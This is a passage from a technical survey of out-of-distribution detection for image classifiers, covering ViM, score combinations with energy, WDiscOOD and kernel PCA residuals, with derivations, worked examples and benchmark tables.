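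Wang and colleagues found both problems in BiT, the ResNet variant on which they also tested NuSA. On Textures, the residual had an AUROC of 97.66%, compared with 81.09% for the energy score. On the plant photographs of iNaturalist, energy did better, with 84.47% compared with 76.76% for the residual. They suggest that iNaturalist requires subtle distinctions between fine-grained classes, which the residual does not capture. Their 2022 method, virtual-logit matching (ViM), combines the residual with class evidence in one score.

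### How ViM computes its score

ViM first moves the origin of feature space so that the bias term disappears from the logits:

$$o = -(W^\top)^{+} b, \qquad x = z-o, \qquad \ell = W^\top z + b = W^\top x$$

The symbol $^{+}$ denotes the pseudo-inverse. Each logit is now the inner product of the shifted feature $x$ with that class's weight vector. This is exact if the weight vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least as many feature dimensions as classes. A ViT-B/16 has fewer dimensions than classes, so in general no origin removes the bias completely, and the formula gives the origin that leaves the smallest remainder. This remainder has little effect because the final score uses the original logits, and $o$ only determines the position of the subspace.

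Next, ViM fits the principal subspace to the shifted training features, without subtracting their mean, and takes the length of the residual:

$$\lVert r(x)\rVert = \lVert x - U_qU_q^\top x\rVert$$

The residual covers 1,048 directions for BiT and 256 for the ViT.

The length then becomes the logit of an extra "unknown" class. It needs rescaling first, because softmax exponentiates its inputs, and a residual much smaller than the largest logit would have almost no effect. ViM sets the scale from a sample of $K$ training images, so that the virtual logit $\ell_0$ has the same average as the largest real logit:

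$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} \max_c \ell_c(x_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} \lVert r(x_i)\rVert}, \qquad \ell_0 = \alpha\,\lVert r(x)\rVert$$

Finally, ViM appends $\ell_0$ to the real logits and applies softmax. The score is the probability of the extra class:

$$\text{ViM}(x) = \frac{e^{\ell_0}}{e^{\ell_0}+\sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{\ell_c}}$$

The sum over the real classes is the exponential of the energy score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{\ell_0}$ therefore gives

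$$\text{ViM}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(\alpha\lVert r(x)\rVert - \text{Energy}(x)\right)}}$$

The ViM score increases with $\alpha\lVert r\rVert - \text{Energy}$, so the two rank all inputs in the same order. For detection, ViM is a weighted difference of two older scores, and the softmax only maps that difference to the range from 0 to 1.

For example, if the training images have a mean top logit of 12 and a mean residual of 6, $\alpha$ is 2. An image with an energy score of 10 and a residual of 4 then has a virtual logit of 8 and a ViM score of $1/(1+e^{2}) = 0.12$. If another image has the same energy score but a residual of 8, its virtual logit is 16 and its ViM score is $1/(1+e^{-6}) = 0.998$.

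ViM scores are not calibrated probabilities. An ordinary training image, with the average residual and the average top logit, has a virtual logit of 12 and an energy score slightly above 12, so ViM gives it a probability of nearly one half of being "unknown".

### The 2022 experiments

Wang and colleagues built OpenImage-O alongside virtual-logit matching because other test sets came from lists of tags, which made them narrow in topic and meant they included images of ImageNet objects. They started from the 125,436 test images of OpenImages, which come from Flickr and were collected without a predefined list of classes. For each image, labellers saw the ten ImageNet-1K classes that a classifier ranked highest, with the example from each class most similar to the image. They decided whether the image belonged to any of these classes or marked it "difficult". At least two people labelled each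 image independently, and it entered the set only if they agreed that it was OOD.

Checking ten classes is much faster than checking 1,000, but it misses any ImageNet object whose class the classifier does not rank in its top ten. These misses may explain some of the 4.9% of sampled images in which Bitterwolf and colleagues later found ImageNet objects.

The table gives AUROC with ImageNet-1K as the ID data. The first five columns of figures are for BiT, and the last is the mean for a ViT-B/16 over the same four test sets. KL matching compares an image's softmax probabilities with the average probabilities of each class, and ReAct clips unusually large activations before computing the energy score.

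| Score | OpenImage-O | Textures | iNaturalist | ImageNet-O | Mean, BiT | Mean, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 84.77% | 81.09% | 84.47% | 63.59% | 78.48% | 94.90% |
| KL matching | 88.96% | 86.92% | 92.95% | 65.68% | 83.63% | 90.89% |
| Residual | 80.58% | 97.66% | 76.76% | 81.57% | 84.14% | 92.93% |
| ReAct | 88.94% | 90.64% | 91.45% | 67.07% | 84.53% | 95.11% |
| Mahalanobis | 83.10% | 97.33% | 85.70% | 80.37% | 86.62% | 96.02% |
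| ViM | 91.54% | 98.92% | 89.30% | 83.87% | 90.91% | 96.23% |

On both BiT and the ViT, ViM beats each of the two scores it combines on every test set, so those scores carry different information. On BiT, it leads the next best method, the Mahalanobis distance, by 4.3 points. However, the way ImageNet-O images were selected penalises logit-based scores. Without that test set, the next best method is ReAct, 2.9 points behind. On the ViT, which was pretrained on the much larger ImageNet-21K, ViM leads the Mahalanobis distance by only 0.2 points.

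Wang and colleagues also tested RepVGG, ResNet-50d, Swin and DeiT, and ViM had the best mean AUROC on all four. But on DeiT its mean FPR95 was 69.95%, worse than the 66.43% for plain softmax confidence. In some later comparisons, ViM did worse than the energy score alone, including on a ResNet-50 and a fine-tuned ViT.

ViM scored all of OpenImage-O from stored features in 1.49 seconds, while the Mahalanobis distance took 2,135 seconds. Most of that gap is probably due to the implementation, since a Mahalanobis detector whose classes share one covariance can rescale each feature once and then compute ordinary distances to the class means.

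On BiT, ViM does worst relative to the other methods on iNaturalist, where KL matching and ReAct both do better. Wang and colleagues link this to the size of the residuals. The mean residual length is 4.65 on iNaturalist, 5.04 on OpenImage-O, 5.16 on ImageNet-O and 8.16 on Textures, and the AUROC of the residual alone rises in the same order. When OOD residuals are barely longer than ID ones, the first term of the score adds little to energy. ViM still improved on energy by 4.8 points on iNaturalist, so even a weak residual helped there. They also state that ViM is limited by the quality of the network's existing features, because it does no training.

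Wang and colleagues varied the subspace dimension over a wide range, and performance changed only slightly on both BiT and the ViT. For networks with fewer feature dimensions than classes, they recommend keeping between a third and two thirds of the dimensions. They also multiplied $\alpha$ by various factors. The original value worked best overall, although other values did better on particular test sets.

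They describe $\alpha$ as giving the two sources equal importance, but it only makes their averages equal. The ranking depends on how much each term varies between images. For example, with $\alpha = 2$, an average residual of 6, and an energy standard deviation of 3, energy dominates if the residual's standard deviation is 0.5, since scaling by $\alpha$ raises it only to 1. If the residual's standard deviation is 2, scaling raises it to 4 and the residual dominates.

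### Multiplying by the reconstruction error

Guan and colleagues combine the same two ingredients by multiplication. Let $e(z)$ be their normalised error, the residual length divided by the feature length. The score is

$$D(z) = \bigl(1-e(z)\bigr)\,\text{Energy}(z)$$

High values indicate familiar inputs. The factor $1-e$ can also multiply other scores. The table gives mean AUROC over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. BATS is another method that restricts features to a typical range before computing energy.

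| Original score | ResNet-50, alone | ResNet-50, with the factor | MobileNetV2, alone | MobileNetV2, with the factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 81.99% | 84.60% | 79.00% | 81.92% |
| Energy | 86.17% | 88.81% | 84.91% | 87.20% |
| BATS | 90.69% | 92.56% | 87.87% | 88.79% |
| ReAct | 92.95% | 95.78% | 88.75% | 91.65% |

The factor improves all eight averages, by 0.9 to 2.9 points. The headline result of 95.78% comes more from ReAct, which adds 6.8 points to energy on the ResNet-50, than from the reconstruction error, which adds another 2.8. With plain energy on that network, the residual again helps most on Textures, adding 6.6 points there and 1.1 to 1.7 on each of the other sets. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-34, the factor raises the AUROC of energy from 93.85% to 94.88% but slightly worsens FPR95, from 24.71% to 25.19%.

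Guan and colleagues chose multiplication partly to avoid a trade-off coefficient like $\alpha$. Expanding the product shows that it still contains one:

$$D(z) = \text{Energy}(z) - \text{Energy}(z)\, e(z)$$

The energy score takes the place of $\alpha$, so an extra 0.1 of normalised error lowers the combined score by 1 when the energy is 10 and by 2 when it is 20. The penalty is therefore largest for images with large logits, which makes sense if the main danger is an unfamiliar image that the classifier accepts with confidence.

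The drawback of multiplying energy by one minus the error is that the product depends on where energy's zero lies, which is partly arbitrary. Suppose image A has an energy of 10 and an error of 0.20, and image B has an energy of 12 and an error of 0.35. Their products are 8.0 and 7.8, so A looks more familiar. Subtracting 5 from every logit lowers both energies by 5 and leaves the class probabilities unchanged, but the products become 4.0 and 4.55, so B looks more familiar. If the energy is negative, a larger error raises the score.

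A sum with a fixed weight does not have this problem, because subtracting 5 from every energy score does not change the order. ViM is still partly affected because it computes $\alpha$ from the logits. In the earlier example, the mean top logit would fall from 12 to 7, and $\alpha$ would fall from 2 to about 1.2 if the residuals stayed the same.

The choice between adding and multiplying may matter less than these examples suggest. In *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Jung and Teoh (2023) combined energy with nearest-neighbour similarity on a ResNet-50. The sum reached a mean AUROC of 92.27% and the product 92.17%, compared with 90.80% for energy alone and 90.19% for similarity alone. Taking the maximum or minimum of the two scores only reproduced the result of one of them, presumably because their scales differed so much that one score always exceeded the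 other.

### WDiscOOD

All the combinations so far need a classifier's logits, which a network trained only to produce features does not have. *WDiscOOD* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) takes the class evidence from the features instead, and needs class labels for the training images but no classifier weights.

It first whitens the features, which means rescaling them so that the spread within classes is the same in every direction. It then applies linear discriminant analysis, which looks for directions $w$ that separate the class means widely relative to the spread within classes:

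$$\max_w \; \frac{w^\top S_b\, w}{w^\top S_w\, w}$$

Here $S_b$ measures the spread between class means and $S_w$ the spread within classes. The best directions (1,000 for a ResNet-50 and 500 for a ViT) span the discriminative space, and the directions perpendicular to them form the residual space. Let $g$ and $h$ be the projections of the whitened feature onto these two spaces. With the sign turned round so that high values mean unusual inputs, the score is

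$$S_{\text{WD}}(z) = \min_c \lVert g - \mu_c^{g}\rVert + \alpha\, \lVert h - \mu^{h}\rVert$$

The first term is the distance to the nearest class mean, and the second is the distance to the mean of all training images. Unlike the PCA residual space, this one can contain directions in which ID features vary a lot, as long as those directions do not separate the classes.

For the ResNet-50, WDiscOOD is close to the Mahalanobis distance. The means of 1,000 classes differ along at most 999 directions, and the discriminative space contains all of them, so every class mean equals the overall mean in the residual space. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is then the sum of the squares of the two distances in $S_{\text{WD}}$, up to a constant scale. WDiscOOD instead adds the unsquared distances and uses $\alpha$ to set their relative weight.

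WDiscOOD's gains over Mahalanobis are modest. Averaged over six OOD test sets, its AUROC was 87.23% on the ResNet-50, against 86.64% for Mahalanobis and 84.91% for ViM. On a ViT the figures were 94.44%, 94.27% and 94.25%. The ResNet-50 comparison is unfair to ViM because ViM depends on the energy score, which had an AUROC of 49.84% on this network, no better than chance. WDiscOOD was also slightly ahead on two networks without a classifier. On CLIP, which learns from pairs of images and captions, it reached 75.74%, compared with 75.31% for Mahalanobis and 67.22% for kNN.

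The discriminative space did better on SUN, Places and iNaturalist, while the residual space did better on Textures, ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O. Wang and colleagues found largely the same pattern with a different subspace and a different source of class evidence, except on OpenImage-O, where energy beat their residual. On the ResNet-50, the residual space alone reached 86.56%, close to the full method and above the 84.01% of the principal-subspace residual. Whitening seems to be essential on that network, since the full method dropped to 81.17% without it.

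### Choosing a weight without knowing the OOD data

Any rule that combines two scores to accept or reject inputs defines a boundary in a plane with one score on each axis. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* (2024) treats the problem this way and allows any boundary for which a more unusual value of either score never turns a rejection into an acceptance. The boundary is a straight line with slope set by $\alpha$ for ViM, a curve for a product of the scores, and a corner for a rule that rejects an input if either score is too unusual.

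A very high energy score can cancel a long residual when the boundary is a line, but not when it is a corner. Yang and colleagues compared these options for CORE, which combines energy with a direction score. The direction score measures whether the part of a feature perpendicular to the predicted class's weight vector points in the usual direction for that class. They standardised both scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on ID data. Averaged over five networks, the AUROC was 80.6% for energy alone, 81.3% for the direction score alone, 84.9% for their sum, and 83.8% for a smooth version of their minimum, which approximates the corner.

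The sum can miss an input when only one signal is anomalous, because standardised scores of −3 and +3 add up to an ordinary 0. It is therefore not the "OR" that Yang and colleagues describe. The smooth minimum is closer to an "OR" but did slightly worse. Yang and colleagues also argue that the two signals fail almost independently because they come from perpendicular parts of the feature. Perpendicular components can still be correlated across images, and the correlations between the scores were 0.30 and 0.40 in the two cases they report, which is low enough for the combination to help.

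A straight line still needs a slope, and the best slope depends on the OOD data. Suppose that energy and residual length are independent and normally distributed, with the same standard deviations $\sigma_E$ and $\sigma_r$ for ID and OOD images. If OOD residuals are longer by $\Delta_r$ on average and OOD energy scores are lower by $\Delta_E$, the AUROC of ViM's score and the best weight are

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha\Delta_r+\Delta_E}{\sqrt{2(\alpha^2\sigma_r^2+\sigma_E^2)}}\right), \qquad \alpha^* = \frac{\Delta_r/\sigma_r^2}{\Delta_E/\sigma_E^2}$$

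where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Let $\sigma_r = 1$ and $\sigma_E = 3$, and take two invented OOD sets. One resembles Textures, with much longer residuals and almost normal energy ($\Delta_r = 3$, $\Delta_E = 1$). The other resembles iNaturalist, with the evidence mostly in the logits ($\Delta_r = 0.5$, $\Delta_E = 4.5$).

| $\alpha$ | AUROC, texture-like set | AUROC, plant-like set |
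|---|---|---|
| 1 (best for the plant-like set) | 81.4% | 86.8% |
| 2 | 91.5% | 86.0% |
| 5 | 97.4% | 80.2% |
| 27 (best for the texture-like set) | 98.4% | 68.0% |

The ideal weights differ by a factor of 27, but a weight of 2 is a reasonable compromise. Compared with a weight of 1, it loses less than a point on the plant-like set and gains ten points on the texture-like one. Wang and colleagues similarly found it easy to tune $\alpha$ for some kinds of OOD data but hard to improve the results on all of them at once. A fixed $\alpha$ can therefore work reasonably well without being the best choice for any particular kind of input.

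A single value of $\alpha$ also does not carry over between networks. Chen and colleagues set it to 5 for the ResNet-50 and 1 for the ViT, and give no formula for computing it from ID data. *Energy-Aware NECO for Single-Pass Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) uses weights of 0.6 for the subspace ratio and 0.4 for energy, chosen by experiment.

Some recent methods try to avoid a fixed weight. *TriScore* standardises three scores on ID data and then gives more weight to whichever is most atypical for the current input, which moves its decision boundary from a line towards a corner. A simpler option is to average the scores' percentile ranks. *Revisiting Energy-based Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026) did this with an energy score and an autoencoder's reconstruction error on two tabular datasets. The AUROC was 74.50% on bank marketing records and 99.53%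 on network traffic, compared with 74.30% and 99.49% for a tuned weighted sum. If this also holds for image features, tuning the weight carefully gains little.

*Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) reports that adding scores sometimes lowered performance, and that it is unclear in advance which ones to include. The formula above shows one way a second score can do harm. If OOD residuals are the same length as ID residuals, $\Delta_r$ is zero, and any positive $\alpha$ only adds noise to the energy score. If OOD residuals are shorter, as can happen when OOD features are short, the residual term moves the combined score in the wrong direction.

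## Kernel PCA and curved subspaces

Class evidence can make up for a weak residual, but a surface that fits the ID features more closely might strengthen the residual itself. The subspaces so far have all been flat. If ID features lie near a curved surface, any flat subspace that contains them also contains regions with no ID features, and OOD features that fall there also have zero residual.

Suppose the training features are two-dimensional and spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. Their variance is the same in every direction, so no direction is a better principal component than any other. If PCA keeps only the horizontal direction, the training point $(0, 1)$ has a residual of 1, while the centre of the circle, which is far from all the training data, has a residual of zero. If PCA keeps both directions, every point in the plane has a residual of zero. Real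 features can have a similar arrangement, since the classes of a collapsed classifier also surround an empty region.

A third coordinate solves the problem. Map each point $x = (x_1, x_2)$ to

$$\varphi(x) = (x_1,\; x_2,\; x_1^2+x_2^2)$$

The last coordinate is 1 for every point on the circle, so the mapped training data lie in a plane. PCA with two directions finds this plane, and the residual is the distance from it, $|x_1^2+x_2^2-1|$.

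| Point | Residual, one direction kept | Residual, both directions kept | Residual after the mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), on the circle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1), on the circle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0), the centre | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (3, 0), outside | 0 | 0 | 8 |

### Kernels and the error in the mapped space

With real features, nobody knows in advance which coordinates to add. Kernel methods add a great many at once and avoid computing them. A kernel is a function that returns the inner product of two mapped points directly from the original ones, $k(x,y) = \varphi(x)^\top\varphi(y)$. In the circle example it is $k(x,y) = x^\top y + \lVert x\rVert^2\lVert y\rVert^2$. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

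$$k(x,y) = e^{-\gamma\lVert x-y\rVert^2}$$

which corresponds to a mapping with infinitely many coordinates. It equals 1 when the points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, faster for a larger $\gamma$. A large $\gamma$ therefore means a narrow kernel.

In *Nonlinear component analysis as a kernel eigenvalue problem*, Schölkopf, Smola and Müller (1998) rewrote PCA to use the data only through inner products. Replacing these inner products with a kernel gives kernel PCA, which fits a flat subspace in the kernel's feature space. This subspace generally corresponds to a curved surface in the original space.

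A detector based on reconstruction error needs only the distance from the mapped input to the subspace. Hoffmann (2005) derives this distance from kernel values alone in *Cylindrical potential*, a section of a thesis. The detector does not need an original point that maps to the reconstruction, and usually none exists. In the circle example, the plane at height 1 contains $(0.5, 0, 1)$, but no two-dimensional point maps there because $(0.5, 0)$ has a squared length of 0.25. Applications such as denoising need a cleaned-up version of the input, so they have to find a point that maps approximately to the reconstruction, which is known as the pre-image problem.

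The first step is to centre the kernel, which has the same effect as subtracting the mean from every mapped point:

$$\tilde k(x,y) = k(x,y) - \frac1n\sum_{r} k(x,z_r) - \frac1n\sum_{r} k(y,z_r) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{r,s} k(z_r,z_s)$$

Next, compute $\tilde k$ for every pair of training features and find the unit eigenvectors $a_l$ and eigenvalues $\kappa_l$ of the resulting $n \times n$ matrix. Each principal direction is a weighted sum of the mapped training features, with weights $a_l/\sqrt{\kappa_l}$. The coordinate of a new feature along that direction, and its squared error after keeping $q$ directions, are

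$$t_l(z) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa_l}}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_{l,i}\,\tilde k(z,z_i), \qquad E(z) = \tilde k(z,z) - \sum_{l=1}^{q} t_l(z)^2$$

As before, the squared residual follows from Pythagoras' theorem. It is the squared distance from the mean minus the squared length inside the subspace. For the point $(3, 0)$ with training points $(\pm1, 0)$ and $(0, \pm1)$, the squared distance is 73 and the squared length inside the subspace is 9. The squared residual is therefore 64, which is the square of the 8 in the table.

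### Hoffmann's novelty detector

Hoffmann first used this error to complete partial patterns, and suggested in the thesis that it could also detect novelty. *Kernel PCA for novelty detection* (Hoffmann, 2007) then tested this on artificial two-dimensional data, handwritten digits and breast-cancer cytology, with results competitive with other methods.

With a Gaussian kernel and no principal directions kept ($q=0$), the reconstruction error is the squared distance from the mean in the mapped space, which is a constant minus $\frac2n\sum_i k(z,z_i)$. Hoffmann (2005) notes in *Spherical potential* that this sum is proportional to a Parzen density estimate, which adds up small Gaussian bumps centered on the training points. Kernel PCA with $q=0$ therefore flags points in regions of low estimated density. Each direction kept removes from the error a kind of variation that is normal for the training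 data.

That correction can matter a lot. Hoffmann (2005), in *Spherical compared to cylindrical potential*, drew a boundary around an artificial dataset made of a ring, a line and a square, choosing the contour that enclosed the same area as the distribution. The boundary contained 68.2% of the data points with no directions kept and 93.7% with 40. For points arranged in a vortex, the figures were 25.6% and 95.0%.

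Two dimensions are an easy setting, however. The Gaussian kernel is round, so kernel PCA may need many bumps to describe an elongated cloud of points that a single ellipsoid would capture, and this matters more in higher dimensions. Hoffmann, in *Discussion*, gives this as a possible reason why a mixture of ordinary PCA models did better on data from a simulated robot arm. The kernel matrix also has $n^2$ entries for $n$ training points, or about 1.6 trillion for the 1,281,167 training images of ImageNet-1K.

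### A kernel for classifier features

Fang and colleagues applied kernel PCA to the features of trained classifiers in 2024 and extended the method in 2025. They based their kernels on the two components of the nearest-neighbour score, unit-length rescaling and Euclidean distance. The nearest-neighbour score performs markedly worse without the rescaling.

Rescaling is itself a kernel mapping. The inner product of two rescaled features is the cosine of the angle between them, so ordinary PCA on $\hat z = z/\lVert z\rVert$ is kernel PCA with a cosine kernel. Fang and colleagues argue that it helps because OOD features differ in length from ID features, so subtracting the ID mean shifts them to the wrong place (the length-and-angle formula describes the same problem). For the second ingredient, they apply a Gaussian kernel to the rescaled features:

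$$k(z,z') = e^{-\gamma\lVert \hat z-\hat z'\rVert^2} = e^{-2\gamma(1-\cos\angle(z,z'))}$$

The second form shows that this cosine-Gaussian kernel depends only on the angle between two features. To avoid the huge kernel matrix, Fang and colleagues use either of two approximations to replace the infinite-dimensional mapping with a few thousand coordinates, then run ordinary PCA on those.

Random Fourier features are cosine waves with random directions, frequencies and phases:

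$$\phi_i(z) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{M}}\,\cos(\omega_i^\top \hat z+u_i), \qquad i = 1,\dots,M$$

Each entry of $\omega_i$ comes from a normal distribution with variance $2\gamma$, and $u_i$ is uniform between 0 and $2\pi$. The product of two such waves contains $\cos(\omega_i^\top(\hat z-\hat z'))$ plus a term that depends on the phase and averages to zero. The average of the first term over all $\omega_i$ is exactly the Gaussian kernel. With the $M = 4{,}096$ waves used for the ResNet-50, the standard error of the approximation is at most $1/\sqrt M$, or about 0.016.

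The Nyström approximation uses data instead of random waves. It picks $M$ training features as landmarks, computes the $M \times M$ matrix of kernel values between them, and finds its eigenvectors $V$ and eigenvalues $\Lambda$. A feature's new coordinates come from its similarity to each landmark $\bar z_j$:

$$\phi(z) = \Lambda^{-1/2}V^\top\,[\,k(z,\bar z_1),\dots,k(z,\bar z_M)\,]^\top$$

The complete detector has five steps:

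1. Rescale every training feature to unit length.
2. Apply one of the two mappings.
3. Compute the mean and covariance of the mapped training features, and keep the leading $q$ eigenvectors.
4. For a new input, rescale and map its feature in the same way, and subtract the training mean.
5. Take the length of the residual from the subspace as the score.

Fang and colleagues also compared random features with a version that works from the kernel matrix, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The random features detected OOD images better. But the printed formula for the kernel-matrix version omits the division by $\sqrt{\kappa_l}$ and the part of a mapped input that no combination of training points can reproduce. If the experiment followed this formula, its result is not evidence that the random-feature approximation beats exact kernel PCA.

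### Why low-energy landmarks

Nyström methods often use randomly chosen landmarks to approximate the kernel well over the whole dataset. Fang and colleagues instead use the training images with the lowest energy scores, the ones the classifier is least sure about, as landmarks. They used 2,048 for the ResNet-50.

They reason that landmarks chosen at random fall mostly in the dense parts of the training data and leave gaps near the edge. ID inputs in these gaps would have large errors, so the detector would need a high threshold to accept them, which would also let in OOD inputs. Landmarks near the edge fill the gaps and allow a lower threshold.

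This argument has a problem because the detector measures its residual within the Nyström coordinates, which describe only the part of a mapped feature that the landmarks can reproduce. A large distance to the nearest landmark mostly affects the part that the coordinates leave out. A feature that resembles no landmark has kernel values near zero and maps to a point near the origin. Its error is then about the same whatever the image shows, and never more than the length of the mapped training mean.

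Another explanation may fit the algorithm better. OOD images also tend to have low energy, so they may resemble the low-energy landmarks more than ordinary ID images do. That would give them longer mapped vectors and possibly longer residuals. Fang and colleagues did not test this. Under either explanation, the choice of landmarks adds information from the logits to a score that otherwise uses only features.

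### How much of the gain comes from curvature

Fang and colleagues attribute plain PCA's failure to the non-linear arrangement of ID and OOD features. Their ablation on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K measures how much each step adds in AUROC.

| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PCA | 52.01% | 44.86% | 45.19% | 87.77% | 57.46% |
| Cosine kernel | 83.41% | 79.93% | 73.83% | 98.29% | 83.86% |
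| Cosine-Gaussian, random features | 89.32% | 83.74% | 78.91% | 98.14% | 87.53% |
| Cosine-Gaussian, Nyström, high-energy landmarks | 83.49% | 79.73% | 73.62% | 98.33% | 83.79% |
| Cosine-Gaussian, Nyström, uniform landmarks | 88.06% | 84.59% | 78.63% | 97.41% | 87.17% |
| Cosine-Gaussian, Nyström, low-energy landmarks | 91.18% | 90.20% | 85.30% | 97.41% | 91.02% |

Normalisation alone adds 26.4 points, which is 88% of the total gain with random features and 79% of the gain with low-energy landmarks. The cosine kernel is technically non-linear, since doubling a feature vector does not double its mapped version, but it only discards the vector's length. PCA still fits a flat subspace to the normalised features.

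The Gaussian kernel, which does bend the surface, adds another 3.7 points with random features and 3.3 with uniform landmarks. Low-energy landmarks add 3.9 more, but that gain comes from the landmarks, since the kernel is unchanged. With high-energy landmarks, the Gaussian kernel gains nothing, and its results are within about 0.2 points of the cosine kernel's on every test set.

The same comparison on other networks gives a mixed picture. The CIFAR-10 figures are averages over five OOD datasets.

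| Network | kNN | Cosine | Cosine-Gaussian, random features | Cosine-Gaussian, Nyström |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1K, standard training | 85.01% | 83.86% | 87.53% | 91.02% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1K, contrastive training | 90.91% | 92.24% | 92.86% | 94.94% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, standard training | 94.15% | 91.20% | 94.95% | 95.25% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, contrastive training | 97.93% | 98.07% | 98.37% | 98.31% |

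With random features, the Gaussian kernel adds almost four points after standard training but less than one after contrastive training. Contrastive training may already arrange the features so that a flat subspace fits them well. On the CIFAR-10 network with standard training, the effect depends heavily on the OOD data. AUROC rises from 80.24% to 89.14% on Places365 but falls from 97.57% to 96.53% on SVHN.

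Other curved surfaces can be worse than a flat one. With random approximations, adding a polynomial kernel to the cosine kernel lowered the ImageNet mean to 77.95%, and adding a Laplacian kernel, which uses the sum of absolute differences, lowered it to 80.60%. Fang and colleagues conclude that neither kernel improves on cosine alone, but their Nyström result for the Laplacian kernel, 86.71%, contradicts this. The contradiction again suggests that the landmarks matter at least as much as the kernel's shape.

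One result favours curvature. As a comparison, Fang and colleagues trained a small autoencoder on the ResNet-50's features, apparently without normalising them, and its reconstruction error reached a mean AUROC of 82.79%. Plain PCA on the same kind of features scored 25 points lower, so a curved surface may give much of the same improvement as normalisation. But a flat subspace on normalised features is simpler to fit and does at least as well.

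The advantage of the curved surface also depends on what it is combined with. When the errors are combined with energy using Guan and colleagues' product, the mean AUROC is 88.81% for their length-normalised PCA error, 89.42% for the cosine kernel and 92.61% for the cosine-Gaussian kernel with random features. With ReAct in place of energy, the mean AUROC is 95.76% for the PCA error, 95.49% for the cosine kernel and 95.98% for the cosine-Gaussian kernel. Using low-energy landmarks raises the cosine-Gaussian figure to 96.79%.

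### Cost compared with nearest neighbours

Unlike kNN, kernel PCA does not need the full set of training features once it has the mapping, the mean and the retained directions. Fang and colleagues measured both methods on the same machine, using features from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K.

| Method | Time per image | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| kNN | 15.59 ms | 20 GiB |
| Kernel PCA, random features | 0.464 ms | 93 MiB |
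| Kernel PCA, Nyström | 0.212 ms | 83 MiB |

The Nyström version is about 70 times faster than kNN and needs about 250 times less storage. The times exclude the network's own computation, which is the same for every method. The kNN storage figure corresponds to eight bytes per number. Single precision would halve it, but kNN would still need more than 100 times as much storage as the Nyström version.

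### Kernel width and other settings

The width of the Gaussian kernel decides whether the method does anything that ordinary PCA does not. For a very wide kernel, $\gamma$ is small and the exponential is almost a straight line:

$$e^{-\gamma\lVert x-y\rVert^2} \approx 1-\gamma\lVert x\rVert^2-\gamma\lVert y\rVert^2+2\gamma\,x^\top y$$

Centring removes every term that depends on only one of the two points and leaves $2\gamma$ times the centred inner product, which is the kernel of linear PCA. *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (2026) proves that the eigenvalues and principal components, suitably scaled, converge to those of linear PCA as the kernel widens. For the cosine-Gaussian kernel, the limit is PCA on normalised features.

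A very narrow kernel is useless for detection because it gives every new input practically the same error. The kernel value between any two different points is practically zero. For example, two normalised features with a squared distance of 0.5 have a kernel value of 0.995 for $\gamma = 0.01$, 0.61 for $\gamma = 1$ and about $10^{-22}$ for $\gamma = 100$. The mapped training points are then practically perpendicular to one another, so no small subspace can describe them. For a new feature, every coordinate $t_l$ is practically zero and the squared error is practically $1+1/n$.

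This may explain why the Gaussian kernel failed when Fang and colleagues did not normalise the features, where its mean AUROC using random features was 50.60%. The squared distance between two normalised features is at most 4. For raw ResNet-50 features, Guan and colleagues' figures imply an average squared distance of at least 786. A $\gamma$ that suits normalised features would make the kernel practically zero between almost any two raw ones, which would explain the chance-level results on all four test sets. If so, the kernel failed because its width was wrong for raw features, and it might still work on them with a different width.

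In Fang and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-1K, both the Nyström and random-feature versions did best at moderate values of the kernel width parameter $\gamma$. The Nyström version was more accurate but much more sensitive to $\gamma$. It needs enough principal directions to explain more than 99% of the variance, while the random-feature version works better with a smaller share. Using more landmarks or random features helps, and 1,024 low-energy landmarks outperform 4,096 random features.

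Fang and colleagues list manual tuning as a limitation of the method. A user without examples of future OOD inputs cannot choose $\gamma$ by its detection performance. In their 2025 extension, they therefore learned the kernel from ID data alone by fitting a Gaussian process, a kernel-based probabilistic model, to the class labels of the training images. On the ResNet-50, the learned kernel raised the mean AUROC from 87.53% to 89.84% with half as many random features, and from 91.02% to 92.51% with Nyström. Good results on this network therefore do not depend on tuning the width by hand.

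### Results on a vision transformer

Kernel PCA is less impressive on a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. The table shows means over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. NNGuide, from Park and colleagues, combines energy with nearest-neighbour similarity.

| Method | Mean AUROC | Mean FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| kNN | 86.65% | 56.75% |
| Kernel PCA, random features | 87.34% | 51.25% |
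| Energy | 87.94% | 40.97% |
| Kernel PCA, both versions combined | 88.59% | 32.20% |
| Kernel PCA, Nyström | 88.92% | 41.92% |
| ViM | 89.85% | 38.83% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 91.28% | 40.28% |
| NNGuide | 91.31% | 36.97% |

Both versions still beat kNN, but the Nyström version is 2.4 points behind Mahalanobis++ in AUROC, and random features do worse than energy alone. There is no result for the cosine kernel by itself on this network, so it is unclear whether the Gaussian kernel helps here at all. Residual scores as a class are not weak on such networks. In an independent benchmark, *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025), the leading group on fine-tuned vision transformers consisted mainly of reconstruction- and residual-based scores.

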